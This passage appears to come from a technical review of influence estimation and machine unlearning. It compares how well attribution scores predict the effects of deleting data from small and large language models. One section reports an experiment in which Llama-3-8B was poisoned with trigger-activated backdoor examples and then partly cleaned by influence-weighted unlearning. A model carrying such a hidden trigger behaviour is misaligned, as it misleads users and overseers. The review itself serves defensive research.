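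Predictions were also better for examples removed late in training. For the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameters, so it could help identify unreliable scores.

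They attribute most of the error that remains after the AdamW correction to first-order extrapolation. Their experiments can't isolate that error the way MAGIC's can, because AdamW-influence replaces each Hessian with products of gradients. For the two language models, it also tracks only a few hundred randomly chosen parameters at a time and averages the results over ten such sets. Some of the remaining error must come from these approximations to the derivative. They may explain why the correlations are often far below MAGIC's, even though removing one example from one batch is a much smaller change than removing 500 images from the whole run.

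### Sharing backward passes between outputs

MAGIC requires too much computation when someone wants scores for hundreds of outputs. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes by measuring combinations of outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the example weights, and let v be the gradient of one output at those parameters. The scores for that output are the derivatives vᵀJ, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several outputs' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores.

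To estimate each output's scores, the method follows each backward pass with a forward pass. The forward pass takes a direction u in the space of example weights and computes Ju, the change in the final parameters from moving the weights along u. The dot product of Ju with an output's gradient equals the dot product of u with that output's scores. The method uses these dot products to reconstruct the part of each output's scores that lies in the space of measured combinations.

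Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error of the scores, while SPELL gives every output equal weight to raise the average LDS. Some outputs are far more sensitive to the training data than others, so the total error can be small even when the estimates for most outputs are poor. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the overall size of the scores varied by more than eight orders of magnitude between images. With 500 backward passes, MAGE's total error was 0.45% of the total size of the scores, but its average relative error per image was 45%.

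SPELL's LDS depended strongly on how many backward passes it used. These results are for random removals of 1%:

| Backward passes per 100 outputs | ResNet-9 | GPT-2-style model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | about 0.70 | about 0.80 |
| 100 (exact derivatives) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL outperformed the other practical methods in the comparison once it had at least 20 passes per 100 outputs. Still, halving the number of backward passes lowered the LDS by about 0.2 and saved less than half the computation, because each one also needs a forward pass.

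### Higher derivatives for a coherent group

A forward pass can also predict the effect of one chosen deletion on every output at once. If u is −1 for each example in the forget set and 0 for all others, Ju is the predicted change in the final parameters. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) extends the forward pass to higher derivatives. It gives the deleted examples weight 1 − t, so each number in the training run becomes a polynomial in t, and the computer carries the coefficients through every step. The final output is a series in t. Its linear term is the influence estimate, and its value at t = 1 is the predicted output after full removal.

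After three steps of training, the parameter in the ridge example is

b = 0.826 − 0.351t − 0.350t² − 0.125t³

The linear term predicts a change of −0.351 for the whole topic, and all three terms together give the actual change of −0.826. Longer training requires more terms.

Gunn tested the series on a coherent group using microgpt, a minimal language model that learns to generate names, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. Gunn deleted all 18 names containing the letter "x" and measured the loss on the name "max". The retrained models used the same random choices, so seed noise could not explain a failure. The linear prediction was not accurate enough, and adding higher-order terms fixed it. The test covers only one group and one output in a tiny model, but it shows that linear extrapolation can fail for a small coherent group even when the derivative is exact.

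Computing the series for one group takes more computation than retraining without it. Gunn's full method therefore runs the calculation in advance along random directions in the space of example weights and stores the results. A developer can later choose any forget set and any output, and combine the stored results into an approximate series. With 500 random directions, second- and third-order predictions for the "x" names were more accurate than the linear one, despite the extra noise those directions add.

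Gunn proves that using more directions and more terms can make the error as small as desired if the series coefficients shrink quickly enough. Larger forget sets need faster shrinkage. In microgpt, the coefficients shrank fast enough for at least small deletions, but Gunn did not measure how the rate of shrinkage changes with model or training set size.

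## Removing whole families of data from small language models

The tests of exact derivatives removed random examples, except for the 18 names that Gunn deleted from a tiny model's training data. Lee and colleagues computed the same kind of derivative for language models learning arithmetic, and also retrained the models without whole families of training data. Over short stretches of training, their scores predicted the effects of small random removals almost perfectly. But adding up the scores of a whole family would probably have given little indication of the largest effect they found, a fall from 148 solved problems to none.

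### Four families of arithmetic data

The models were similar to GPT-2, with 86 million or 152 million parameters. The researchers trained them from scratch on a corpus that was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic, in four families of equal size:

- worked examples, which state a two-step problem and then write out each step in a fixed format
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176
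- verbal procedures, which describe a two-step calculation in English
- code traces, which show the calculation as a few lines of code

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The model had to write out its answer in the same format as the worked examples. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 a third of the way through training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

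Because a program generated the arithmetic, the researchers could delete every member of a family. They also searched the web text for records in the same formats and found none. A filter applied to natural text, as in the grammar experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, usually misses some of the relevant sentences.

### Full runs and short windows

Lee and colleagues scored each block of 512 tokens by its effect on the test loss, using MAGIC, which follows the derivative backwards through every training step. The 86M model trained for 30,518 steps, and the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each one. Even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. About 45% of the blocks had no finite score.

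Clipping the running derivative whenever it became too large gave every block a finite score, but the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each value comes from 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero or from a moderate correlation. The low LDS values also don't show that linear extrapolation failed, because clipping makes the derivative incorrect. Each clip shrinks the scores from all earlier training steps relative to those from later steps.

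The researchers then scored short windows of training. For the 152M model, each window started from a saved checkpoint and ran for 100 steps on 25,600 new blocks. They repeated each window 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Start of window | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Typical effect of removing 1%, as a share of test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.08% |
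| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.2% |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |

The predictions were accurate, but the effects they predicted were small. The number of solved problems also barely changed within the windows the researchers checked, so the scores explain small changes in loss rather than the model's jump in ability.

A simpler method, which multiplies each block's gradient by the gradient of the test loss at the starting checkpoint, had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same kind of test. It still ranked arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. A list of influential data can therefore look sensible even when the scores don't predict the results of retraining.

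The LDS was much lower for longer windows. For the 86M model with 256 blocks per step, it was 0.57–0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps. The decline probably comes from the extrapolation, even though each removal was only 1% of the data, because the retrained models used the same data order and a derivative growing by 0.5% per step doesn't overflow in 400 steps. The LDS was also lower with smaller batches, at 0.08 with 64 blocks per step, but smaller batches require more steps to cover the same data, so the experiments don't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

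The number of steps at which linear extrapolation fails varies between models, partly because of the learning rate. The ResNet-9 that Chen and colleagues tested had an LDS of 0.91 after 2,000 steps. When Deng and colleagues used influence scores to choose training data for a small digit classifier, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.0001, the best choice was 25 steps, the longest they tried.

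### Deleting one family at a time

To measure what each family contributed, Lee and colleagues returned to the checkpoint at which the 152M model solved 17 problems. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, or passes through the data. A deletion of this size could remove an entire arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text. They ran each deletion with three seeds.

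| Blocks removed | Problems solved, by seed | Average | Difference from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 143, 146, 155 | 148 | |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −148 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 | −22 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 | −9 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 | −4.3 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 | +15 |

Without worked examples, the model stopped improving and could no longer solve the 17 problems it had solved at the start. But it may have lost the answer format rather than the arithmetic, since only the worked examples used that format. The models depended heavily on format. On another set of arithmetic problems, some scored up to 99% in a familiar notation and at most 2% when the same problems were in ordinary English. Testing the model in the verbal or code format after deleting the worked examples would show how much arithmetic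 it could still do.

The random control also differs from the other deletions in how much arithmetic it leaves. Random removal left the data at 50% arithmetic, while removing an arithmetic family lowered this to 42.9% and removing web text raised it to 57.1%. The extra arithmetic could explain the gain of 15 problems after removing web text. If so, having less arithmetic of any kind could explain the small losses after removing code traces or verbal procedures. Removing 3,200 random arithmetic blocks would be a better control. The four arithmetic deletions can be compared with one another, and removing primitive facts reduced the number of problems solved by about 18 more than removing verbal procedures did.

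All these models had seen every family before the checkpoint, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving a family out of later training, not out of the whole corpus. A separate experiment showed that earlier data can matter a great deal. The researchers pretrained one 86M model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Deleting the code traces during the arithmetic phase did no more harm than random removal, so a window limited to that phase would miss most of the benefit of code.

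The effect of a deletion can also depend on the size of the corpus. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences with words such as "anymore" and "ever", the fall was 32 points for their largest corpus but 16 points for one of 68 million tokens. For quantifiers after "there is", which their models learned easily, the fall instead shrank as the corpus grew, from 23 points at 68 million tokens to 10 at 130 million.

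### The summed estimate for a family

Lee and colleagues don't report each family's summed score, but they say each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows. The sum has the same sign as the average, so it would have predicted that deleting a family helps in some windows and hurts in others.

A rough calculation suggests that the predictions could be less than 1% of the test loss. In the window that starts at the deletion checkpoint, removing 256 random blocks typically changed the test loss by about 0.0002, from about 0.1. If 3,200 scores of similar size varied independently around zero, their sum would typically be about 0.0008. A family's sum could be larger, because the actual averages need not be exactly zero. The researchers released the scores for every block, so readers could check this.

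Even if it were exact, the sum wouldn't fairly predict the deletion results, because the scores describe the loss after 100 steps and two epochs, while the deletion experiments measured solved problems after eight epochs. Retraining one of the 100-step windows without the worked examples would test the summed estimate directly.

The averages may be small because thousands of other worked examples teach the same format. If so, the scores would mostly reflect what is peculiar to each block, such as its numbers, which may help on some test problems and hurt on others.

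A family's average score can be informative. In most of the settings that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, sentences with the target pattern had a higher average score than other sentences. The researchers compared correct and incorrect test sentences, which may cancel out some effects unrelated to the pattern.

### Extreme scores and the order of the families

Although the averages were small, worked examples and primitive facts had many blocks with extreme scores. Lee and colleagues measured this with tail lift, a family's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks divided by its share of all blocks. They calculated the same ratio for the most harmful 5%. The table shows the results for the window that starts at the deletion checkpoint.

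| Family | Lift among the most helpful 5% | Lift among the most harmful 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The four arithmetic families have the same order when ranked by helpful lift as when ranked by the damage from deleting them. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If worked examples come first on both measures because they share the test format, only the order of the other three families is informative, and three items would match by chance one time in six. Web text is also in the right place, but deleting it changed the share of arithmetic in the training data, so it isn't a fair fifth item.

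The order was the same for the 86M model on both measures. But that experiment used the same families and test format, so a match caused by the format could easily appear again. Primitive facts are better evidence that format isn't the whole explanation, because they came second on both measures even though they don't share the format or contain any two-step calculation.

Tail lift doesn't predict the direction or size of a deletion's effect. Harmful lift ranks the families in the same order as helpful lift, so someone looking only at the harmful blocks might expect deleting worked examples to help the most. The lift of worked examples was only 23% higher than that of primitive facts, but deleting them reduced the number of problems solved by almost seven times as much. In the last two windows, primitive facts had the highest lift, which lowers the rank correlation with the deletion results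 from 1 to 0.8.

### Why families replicate and blocks don't

The scores of individual blocks depended almost entirely on the training run. When the researchers scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping, the rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds of the 86M model, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. Scores from one run therefore can't identify which individual blocks would matter in another, even if they predict removals from their own run with an LDS of 0.99.

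The family pattern persisted through these changes because it depends on how widely a family's scores vary, not on which blocks get the high scores. Suppose two equally large families have normally distributed scores centred on zero, and one family's scores have twice the spread of the other's. The family with the wider spread contains about 95% of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. This is true in every run, even if each block gets a completely new score each time.

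*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined the sources of the examples with the most extreme influence scores in the Pythia language models. The scores changed over training in a highly consistent way between runs that shared a data order. But if the pattern for a family of data is stable only because its scores always vary widely, even perfect agreement between runs doesn't show whether deleting that family helps or hurts.

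### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

The arithmetic families differed in format, wording and content, so the deletions can't show which of these made the scores unreliable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tried to separate such causes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. For each test question about a function, an attribution method had to find the documents that described it. If N documents describe the function, recall is the share of them that appear among the N highest-scoring documents.

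| Change to the training data | Recall of EK-FAC | Recall of TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 50 documents per function | 0.70 → 0.45 | 0.88 → 0.07 |
| Adding one distractor per document | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| From 25 to 100 functions, with 10 documents each | 0.62 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.16 |

The distractors were short sentences that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function. Redundancy and distractors both made the right documents harder to find. Yu and colleagues found that the number of functions mattered less overall, although EK-FAC's recall fell sharply between 50 and 100 functions. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of redundancy, because every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so adding documents per function meant repeating each one less often. Each document appeared in training 200 times when there was one per function,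 but only four times when there were 50.

Much of the failure came from how the methods computed a document's score. The usual training loss gives a token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model predicts a well-learned fact with p = 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient a hundredfold. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. EK-FAC's average recall rose to 1.00, with or without distractors. On a harder task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, average recall rose from 0.19 to only 0.55.

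These results show that additive scores can find redundant documents. But leaving the factor 1 − p out of the derivative doesn't make the scores better estimates of the size of a deletion's effect. Training uses that factor, so a derivative without it no longer describes the effect of reducing a document's weight.

The researchers also checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences, then chose 50 facts the model had learned. According to annotations, 11,522 training examples stated these facts. The researchers removed either those examples or the same number chosen by another method, then retrained the model. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

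| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of the annotated examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| EK-FAC, standard scores | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC with both changes | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Deleting every annotated example left most of the facts intact. Deleting the examples EK-FAC chose did far more damage, even though most of the annotated examples stayed in the data. According to Yu and colleagues, the highest-scoring examples include ones that teach the general pattern of answers to a kind of question, which would explain why the deletions also damaged related facts. The worked examples may have mattered for a similar reason, since they taught the format every test answer needed.

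If a developer deletes only the documents that state a fact, the model may still be able to answer questions about it. Deleting the highest-scoring documents can remove more of this ability, but it also damages knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

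## Deleting a topic or corpus from a large language model

Researchers could retrain the arithmetic models without each family of data because the models were small. Retraining a large language model to delete one topic usually costs too much, so developers try to change the trained model instead. They can use influence estimates to predict the change in the parameters and apply it directly, to weight examples during further fine-tuning, or to choose which documents to delete. Underestimation matters most when applying the predicted change directly, because the other two uses depend mainly on the scores' relative sizes.

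### Forget sets in published tests

Most published tests use one of two benchmarks. TOFU contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors, and its forget sets cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses much longer texts. In its Books corpus, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it. In its News corpus, both sets consist of BBC articles.

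*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) measured how closely the wording of each forget set resembles that of its retain set. The last column of the table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forget set | Contents | Size | Similarity to retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1% | 2 fictitious authors | 40 questions | 0.17 |
| TOFU 5% | 10 fictitious authors | 200 questions | 0.35 |
| TOFU 10% | 20 fictitious authors | 400 questions | 0.45 |
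| MUSE Books | Harry Potter series | 1.1 million tokens | 0.39 |
| MUSE News | BBC articles | 0.8 million tokens, or up to 3.3 million in a scaling test | 0.96 |

Lee, Huang and colleagues divided the News articles at random, so reports on the same event can end up both inside and outside the forget set, and deleting that set doesn't delete any topic. TOFU's fictitious authors and the Harry Potter books are coherent groups, although the fan wiki describes the same characters and events as the books.

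Both benchmarks fine-tune a pretrained model on the text. Retraining then means fine-tuning the same pretrained model without the forget set, which is feasible even with seven billion parameters. Deleting a topic from a pretraining corpus is a different task, because the documents on that topic may be scattered among trillions of tokens and the model's other abilities may depend on them.

### What happens as the forget set grows

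Lee, Huang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign the forget set a lower probability. Most of the others also limit how much the model can change or add a term to protect its performance on retained text. The researchers measured knowledge by scoring how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

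On News, the original model scored 63.9 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, and the retrained model scored 33.1. Gradient ascent reduced the scores on both these articles and the retained ones to 0. With a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained text, the scores were 50.2 on the articles to be forgotten and 44.8 on the retained ones, so the model forgot too little and still lost some of what it should have kept.

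The researchers then collected more news articles and tested forget sets of four sizes, from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. They measured performance on retained articles after gradient ascent, a related method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), and versions of both with added protection. Performance fell as the forget set grew. Deleting four sets of 0.8 million tokens one after another also caused increasing damage.

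Part of this decline may be due to longer training. Each update used 65,536 tokens, so one pass takes about 12 updates for the smallest forget set and about 50 for the largest. In the main test, the researchers checked performance after each pass and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's. If they used the same rule here, the model with the largest forget set took about four times as many updates before its first check as the model with the smallest.

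At least one later method, BLADE by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, keeps most of its performance as the forget set grows. They combined three scores, for forgetting facts, forgetting exact wording and remembering retained facts, into one number between 0 and 1. In the standard News test, the retrained model scored 0.660 and the strongest competing method, PDU, scored 0.577. PDU fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, while BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 across all the sizes and in a test with four successive deletions. BLADE stops training the model to forget a word once the model is uncertain enough about it, and it protects retained text more strongly whenever the model's performance on that text falls too far.

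A stable score doesn't mean that the model resembles the retrained one. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* introduced another method, EASE, which came closer to the retrained model on News. The table compares the two methods with the retrained model in each study.

| Study | Model | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | Retrained | 32.4 | 55.2 |
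| | BLADE | 54.5 | 49.0 |
| *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) | Retrained | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| | EASE | 32.3 | 49.9 |

On Books, EASE scored 6.0 on questions about the deleted text, while the retrained model scored 30.3. BLADE also forgot more than the retrained model, and its combined score was higher (0.818 compared with 0.739). A method can therefore score higher than the retrained model on such a measure by differing more from that model.

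*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports less favourable results on News. None of the methods it compared removed as many facts as retraining did while keeping more than two thirds of the original model's utility. Differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, scored 26.9 on retained articles in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' test and 46.0 in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. Its scores on questions about the forgotten articles were similar, at 32.9 and 34.8, but in the first test it reproduced far less of those articles' exact wording.

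Unlearning smaller forget sets can also damage knowledge the model should keep. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied NPO to TOFU's 200-question forget set on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The score fell by 22.9 points on forgotten authors and by 15.8 points on retained authors. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for deleting individual facts became less thorough and did more damage to unrelated facts as the number of facts to delete rose from 50 to 1,000.

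These results show that the tested methods handle large deletions poorly, but they don't show that influence estimates are inaccurate. Most of the methods train the model for many steps on a new objective and never predict the result of retraining. This training could damage a model even if the effect of removing data were perfectly linear.

### Adding the predicted change to the parameters

The most direct use of an influence estimate is to move the parameters by the predicted amount:

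new parameters = θ̂ + H⁻¹g

If the loss is quadratic and the forget set supplied a share s of the curvature in some direction, this one-shot update makes only a fraction 1 − s of the required change in that direction. Deleting the whole topic in the ridge example gives s = 10/11, so the update makes 1/11 of the required change in b.

Multiplying the step by 11 would correct it for b but would be wrong for most other parameters. Suppose the same 100 topic examples also affect a parameter c, which represents a writing style. These examples have a target of 1 for c, 890 retained examples have a target of 0, and the penalty again contributes a curvature of 10, so the forget set supplies only a tenth of the curvature for c.

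| | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.909 | 0.100 |
| One-shot update | 0.826 | 0.010 |
| One-shot update multiplied by 11 | 0.000 | −0.890 |
| Retraining | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No single multiplier corrects the ordinary update, because the change in b must be multiplied by 11 and the change in c by only 1.11. Enlarging the whole update enough to correct b pushes c well past the value the retained examples support, which a developer would see as damage to other writing in the same style.

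A Newton step gives the right answer for both parameters because it divides by the curvature of the remaining data, which is 10 for b and 900 for c. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) adapts this idea to language models. Its method, K-FADE, approximates the curvature using only the retain set. In its experiments, including the forget set generally did more harm to the model's other behaviour, as the table would suggest.

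On TOFU, the researchers took a single step. They report that their method matched a retrained model's outputs more closely than earlier methods did and better preserved the model's other abilities. They also used the method to suppress knowledge about biological and cyber weapons in a seven-billion-parameter model, taking eight steps and re-estimating the curvature before each one. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1% for biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% for cybersecurity, but only from 58.4% to 57.2% on a general knowledge test. They had no retrained model to compare against in this case, because nobody knows exactly which training documents the model learned those subjects from.

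K-FADE rescales every step to a length that the researchers choose in advance, so a step that was originally ten times too short would end up the same length as a correct one. The results therefore don't test whether the predicted size of the parameter change is right. They support the direction of the update, but even that can depend on an arbitrary setting, because the damping constant determines how far the parameters move where the retain set supplies almost no curvature.

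Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, compared a one-step update with retraining for image classifiers and a model of purchase records. The update left out the Hessian, and it raised the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. After they removed a random 5% of the examples, test accuracy was always within three percentage points of the retrained model's. But the success rate of an attack that tries to identify training examples differed from its rate on the retrained model by 2.5 to 23.6 points. They tested only one drop fraction, and random groups of this size cause little extrapolation error.

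No published study appears to compare an unscaled one-shot influence update with retraining a large language model at several forget-set sizes. The claim that such updates are too small to delete a whole topic therefore depends on theory, tests in simpler models, and Gunn's deletion of 18 names from a tiny language model.

### Recomputing the derivative as the topic disappears

A developer could also remove the topic in stages and calculate a new derivative before each stage. In the ridge example, suppose the weight of all the topic examples falls by a tenth at a time, and the developer refits the model exactly after each stage. With m topic examples' worth of weight remaining, the derivative predicts that removing another ten changes b by

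−10 × 10/(m + 10)²

Adding this up for m = 100, 90 and so on down to 10 gives −0.558, while the actual change is −0.909.

| Number of stages | Sum of predicted changes | Share of the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | 9% |
| 10 | −0.558 | 61% |
| 100 | −0.861 | 95% |

With ten stages, most of the remaining error comes from the last stage. Removing the final tenth lowers b from 0.5 to 0, but the derivative at that point predicts a drop of only 0.25. A developer who stops before the last stage because the earlier predictions were accurate would miss more than half of the effect.

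This is a demonstration rather than a practical method, because each exact refit is a training run. If the developer instead adds each predicted change to the parameters and continues from there, the total after ten stages is −0.455, because errors from earlier stages carry over. One Newton step would give the exact answer because the loss is quadratic, so taking ten would not improve it. For a language model, repeated updates could follow the curved path better than a single one, but each would need a new estimate of the curvature and would add approximation error.

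### Using influence scores as training weights

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, used influence estimates to decide how strongly each example should affect further fine-tuning. The method requires a small forget set and some clean examples to retain. It estimates the influence of every example on every other and gives each forget example a score of the form

score = α × average influence on forget examples − β × average influence on retained examples

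An example gets a high score if it strongly affects the other forget examples but has little effect on the retained ones. For the main tests, Zhao and colleagues also added terms based only on the answers in the forget examples. They then centred and rescaled the scores, limited extreme values, and converted them to weights that average one. Fine-tuning raises the weighted loss on the forget set and lowers the loss on the retained examples, updating only a small set of added parameters.

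If every influence estimate were ten times too small, the weights would be practically the same, because the rescaling removes any common factor. Errors that differ between examples would still change the weights.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B after training it to give strange science-fiction answers whenever an instruction contained certain triggers. Of the 7,991 training examples, 799 were poisoned this way, and the forget set contained only about 40 of those 799. The table shows how often the triggers worked and the model's perplexity on clean text (lower is better).

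| Model | Triggers seen in training | New triggers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning with equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| Weights from influence within each set | 16.3% | 10.9% | 44.9 |
| Full RapidUn weights | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without all poisoned examples | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

Most of the improvement over equal weights came from estimates within the forget set and within the retained set. Estimates between the two sets added less. Zhao and colleagues also varied the forget set from 10 to 80 examples. With 10 examples, the seen triggers worked 24% of the time after RapidUn, compared with 39% for equal weights. RapidUn remained better with larger forget sets.

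This test differs from deleting a corpus because the 40 examples are a sample of an unwanted behaviour, and the other poisoned examples aren't used to unlearn it. The researchers say their results don't establish that RapidUn is equivalent to retraining, which was clearly better in the table. On a larger dataset, retraining took 10 hours and RapidUn about 8 minutes, so RapidUn could still be useful when a quick reduction in the behaviour is enough.

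### Using influence scores to choose what to delete

Influence scores can also help a developer find documents that a deletion request missed. One weakness, as with any search by score, is that examples with many near-copies get low scores. A developer can partly make up for this by searching the corpus for text similar to the top-scoring documents.

A related calculation can show whether unlearning the requested documents is likely to affect others that the model has memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) considers one step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, with learning rate η. To first order, the average loss on another set D rises by

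η × (gradient of the loss on F) · (gradient of the loss on D)

Unlearning F should weaken the model's memory of D if the product is positive and strengthen it if the product is negative. The calculation needs no Hessian, and the developer can use it to find a conflict with retained text before changing the model. But the calculation describes the effect of one small unlearning step, not of removing F from the training data, and the gradients may change after a few steps.

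The choice of documents also depends on the goal. When someone asks to delete an author's work, the forget set is that work, regardless of its influence scores. If the goal is to remove an ability, the most influential documents may be about something else, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with encyclopedia facts.

### Related text in the retain set

The first-order estimate underestimates the effect of deletion most when nothing similar to the forget set remains in the training data. When related text remains, the estimate is more accurate, but deletion changes the model less. Both effects appear in the ridge example if some retained documents also have a target of 1 for b when the original 100 are deleted.

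| Related documents retained | b before deletion | b after retraining | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.000 | −0.083 | −0.909 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.500 | −0.069 | −0.417 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.909 | −0.023 | −0.043 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | −0.0008 | −0.0009 | 1.1 |

With only ten related documents left, the retrained model keeps more than half of what it had learned. With a thousand left, the influence estimate is accurate to about 10% and correctly predicts that deletion will have almost no effect. A developer who sees a small predicted effect therefore can't tell whether the topic is well covered elsewhere or the estimate is far too low. The share of the curvature that comes from the forget set would distinguish the two cases.

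Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested this problem on image classifiers. They altered some training images to make similar versions with the same label, then retrained the models without the originals and tried to reconstruct the deleted images from the retrained models. The reconstructions no longer resembled the deleted images when the training data had contained no similar versions, but still did when similar versions remained.

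The researchers fine-tuned language models with one to three billion parameters on harmful questions and answers, along with paraphrases of them. They then used eight approximate methods to unlearn one original at a time. In most cases, the model still answered 50 paraphrases of the deleted question better than it had before fine-tuning. Leaving paraphrases in the data also made the original harder to unlearn. The researchers didn't retrain the models, so these tests don't separate the effect of the remaining paraphrases from the failures of the unlearning methods.

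Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to remove an example's full influence. But an image reconstructed from the retrained model may be a copy of a similar image that remained in the training set. The result therefore shows that information can survive deletion, but doesn't show that the deleted image still affects the model. For images, the researchers suggest also removing the most similar training examples, which changes the forget set and requires choosing a similarity threshold.

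Models can also recover a deleted fact by combining others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) checks whether a model still knows related facts that would support the deleted one. Measured unlearning success was often much lower under this check than under tests of the deleted fact alone. Preventing every such inference could require deleting a large amount of ordinary text.

### Whether retraining is the right reference

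In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only when the goal is to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would call other goals suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. A model trained to refuse questions about a book may never quote it, but the book can still influence its other answers.

The main example is a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. If the model refuses to answer the original problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, it has not unlearned the data. If retraining without the data would remove that skill, unlearning must remove it too, even if the developer would like to keep it. Likewise, the unlearned model should keep any knowledge that the retrained model would have.

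Yoon and colleagues accept several objections but say they concern different goals. Retraining the largest models may be impossible in practice. A retrained model may invent answers where it has lost evidence, and it may still answer questions about the forget set when the same information appears elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning means the same thing even when a perfect comparison is impractical, and that a developer who can't retrain should choose a substitute and say what it does and doesn't approximate.

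This view fits a request to delete particular documents, because the retrained model shows what those documents contributed. But if the demand is that nobody be able to obtain some information from the model, such as dangerous knowledge, a retrained model that can still explain it is a failure, whatever the explanation was learned from. McKinney and colleagues likewise treat suppressing outputs and approximating retraining as separate goals. For suppression, the developer has to test what users can get the model to produce, because an accurate estimate of the effect of deletion isn't enough.

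Retraining can also fail to protect privacy. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that an attacker may be able to extract deleted text by comparing the models from before and after retraining. The size of the forget set made relatively little difference to the attack. The leak can occur even if the new model is exactly what training without the data would produce, because the attacker also has access to the old model.

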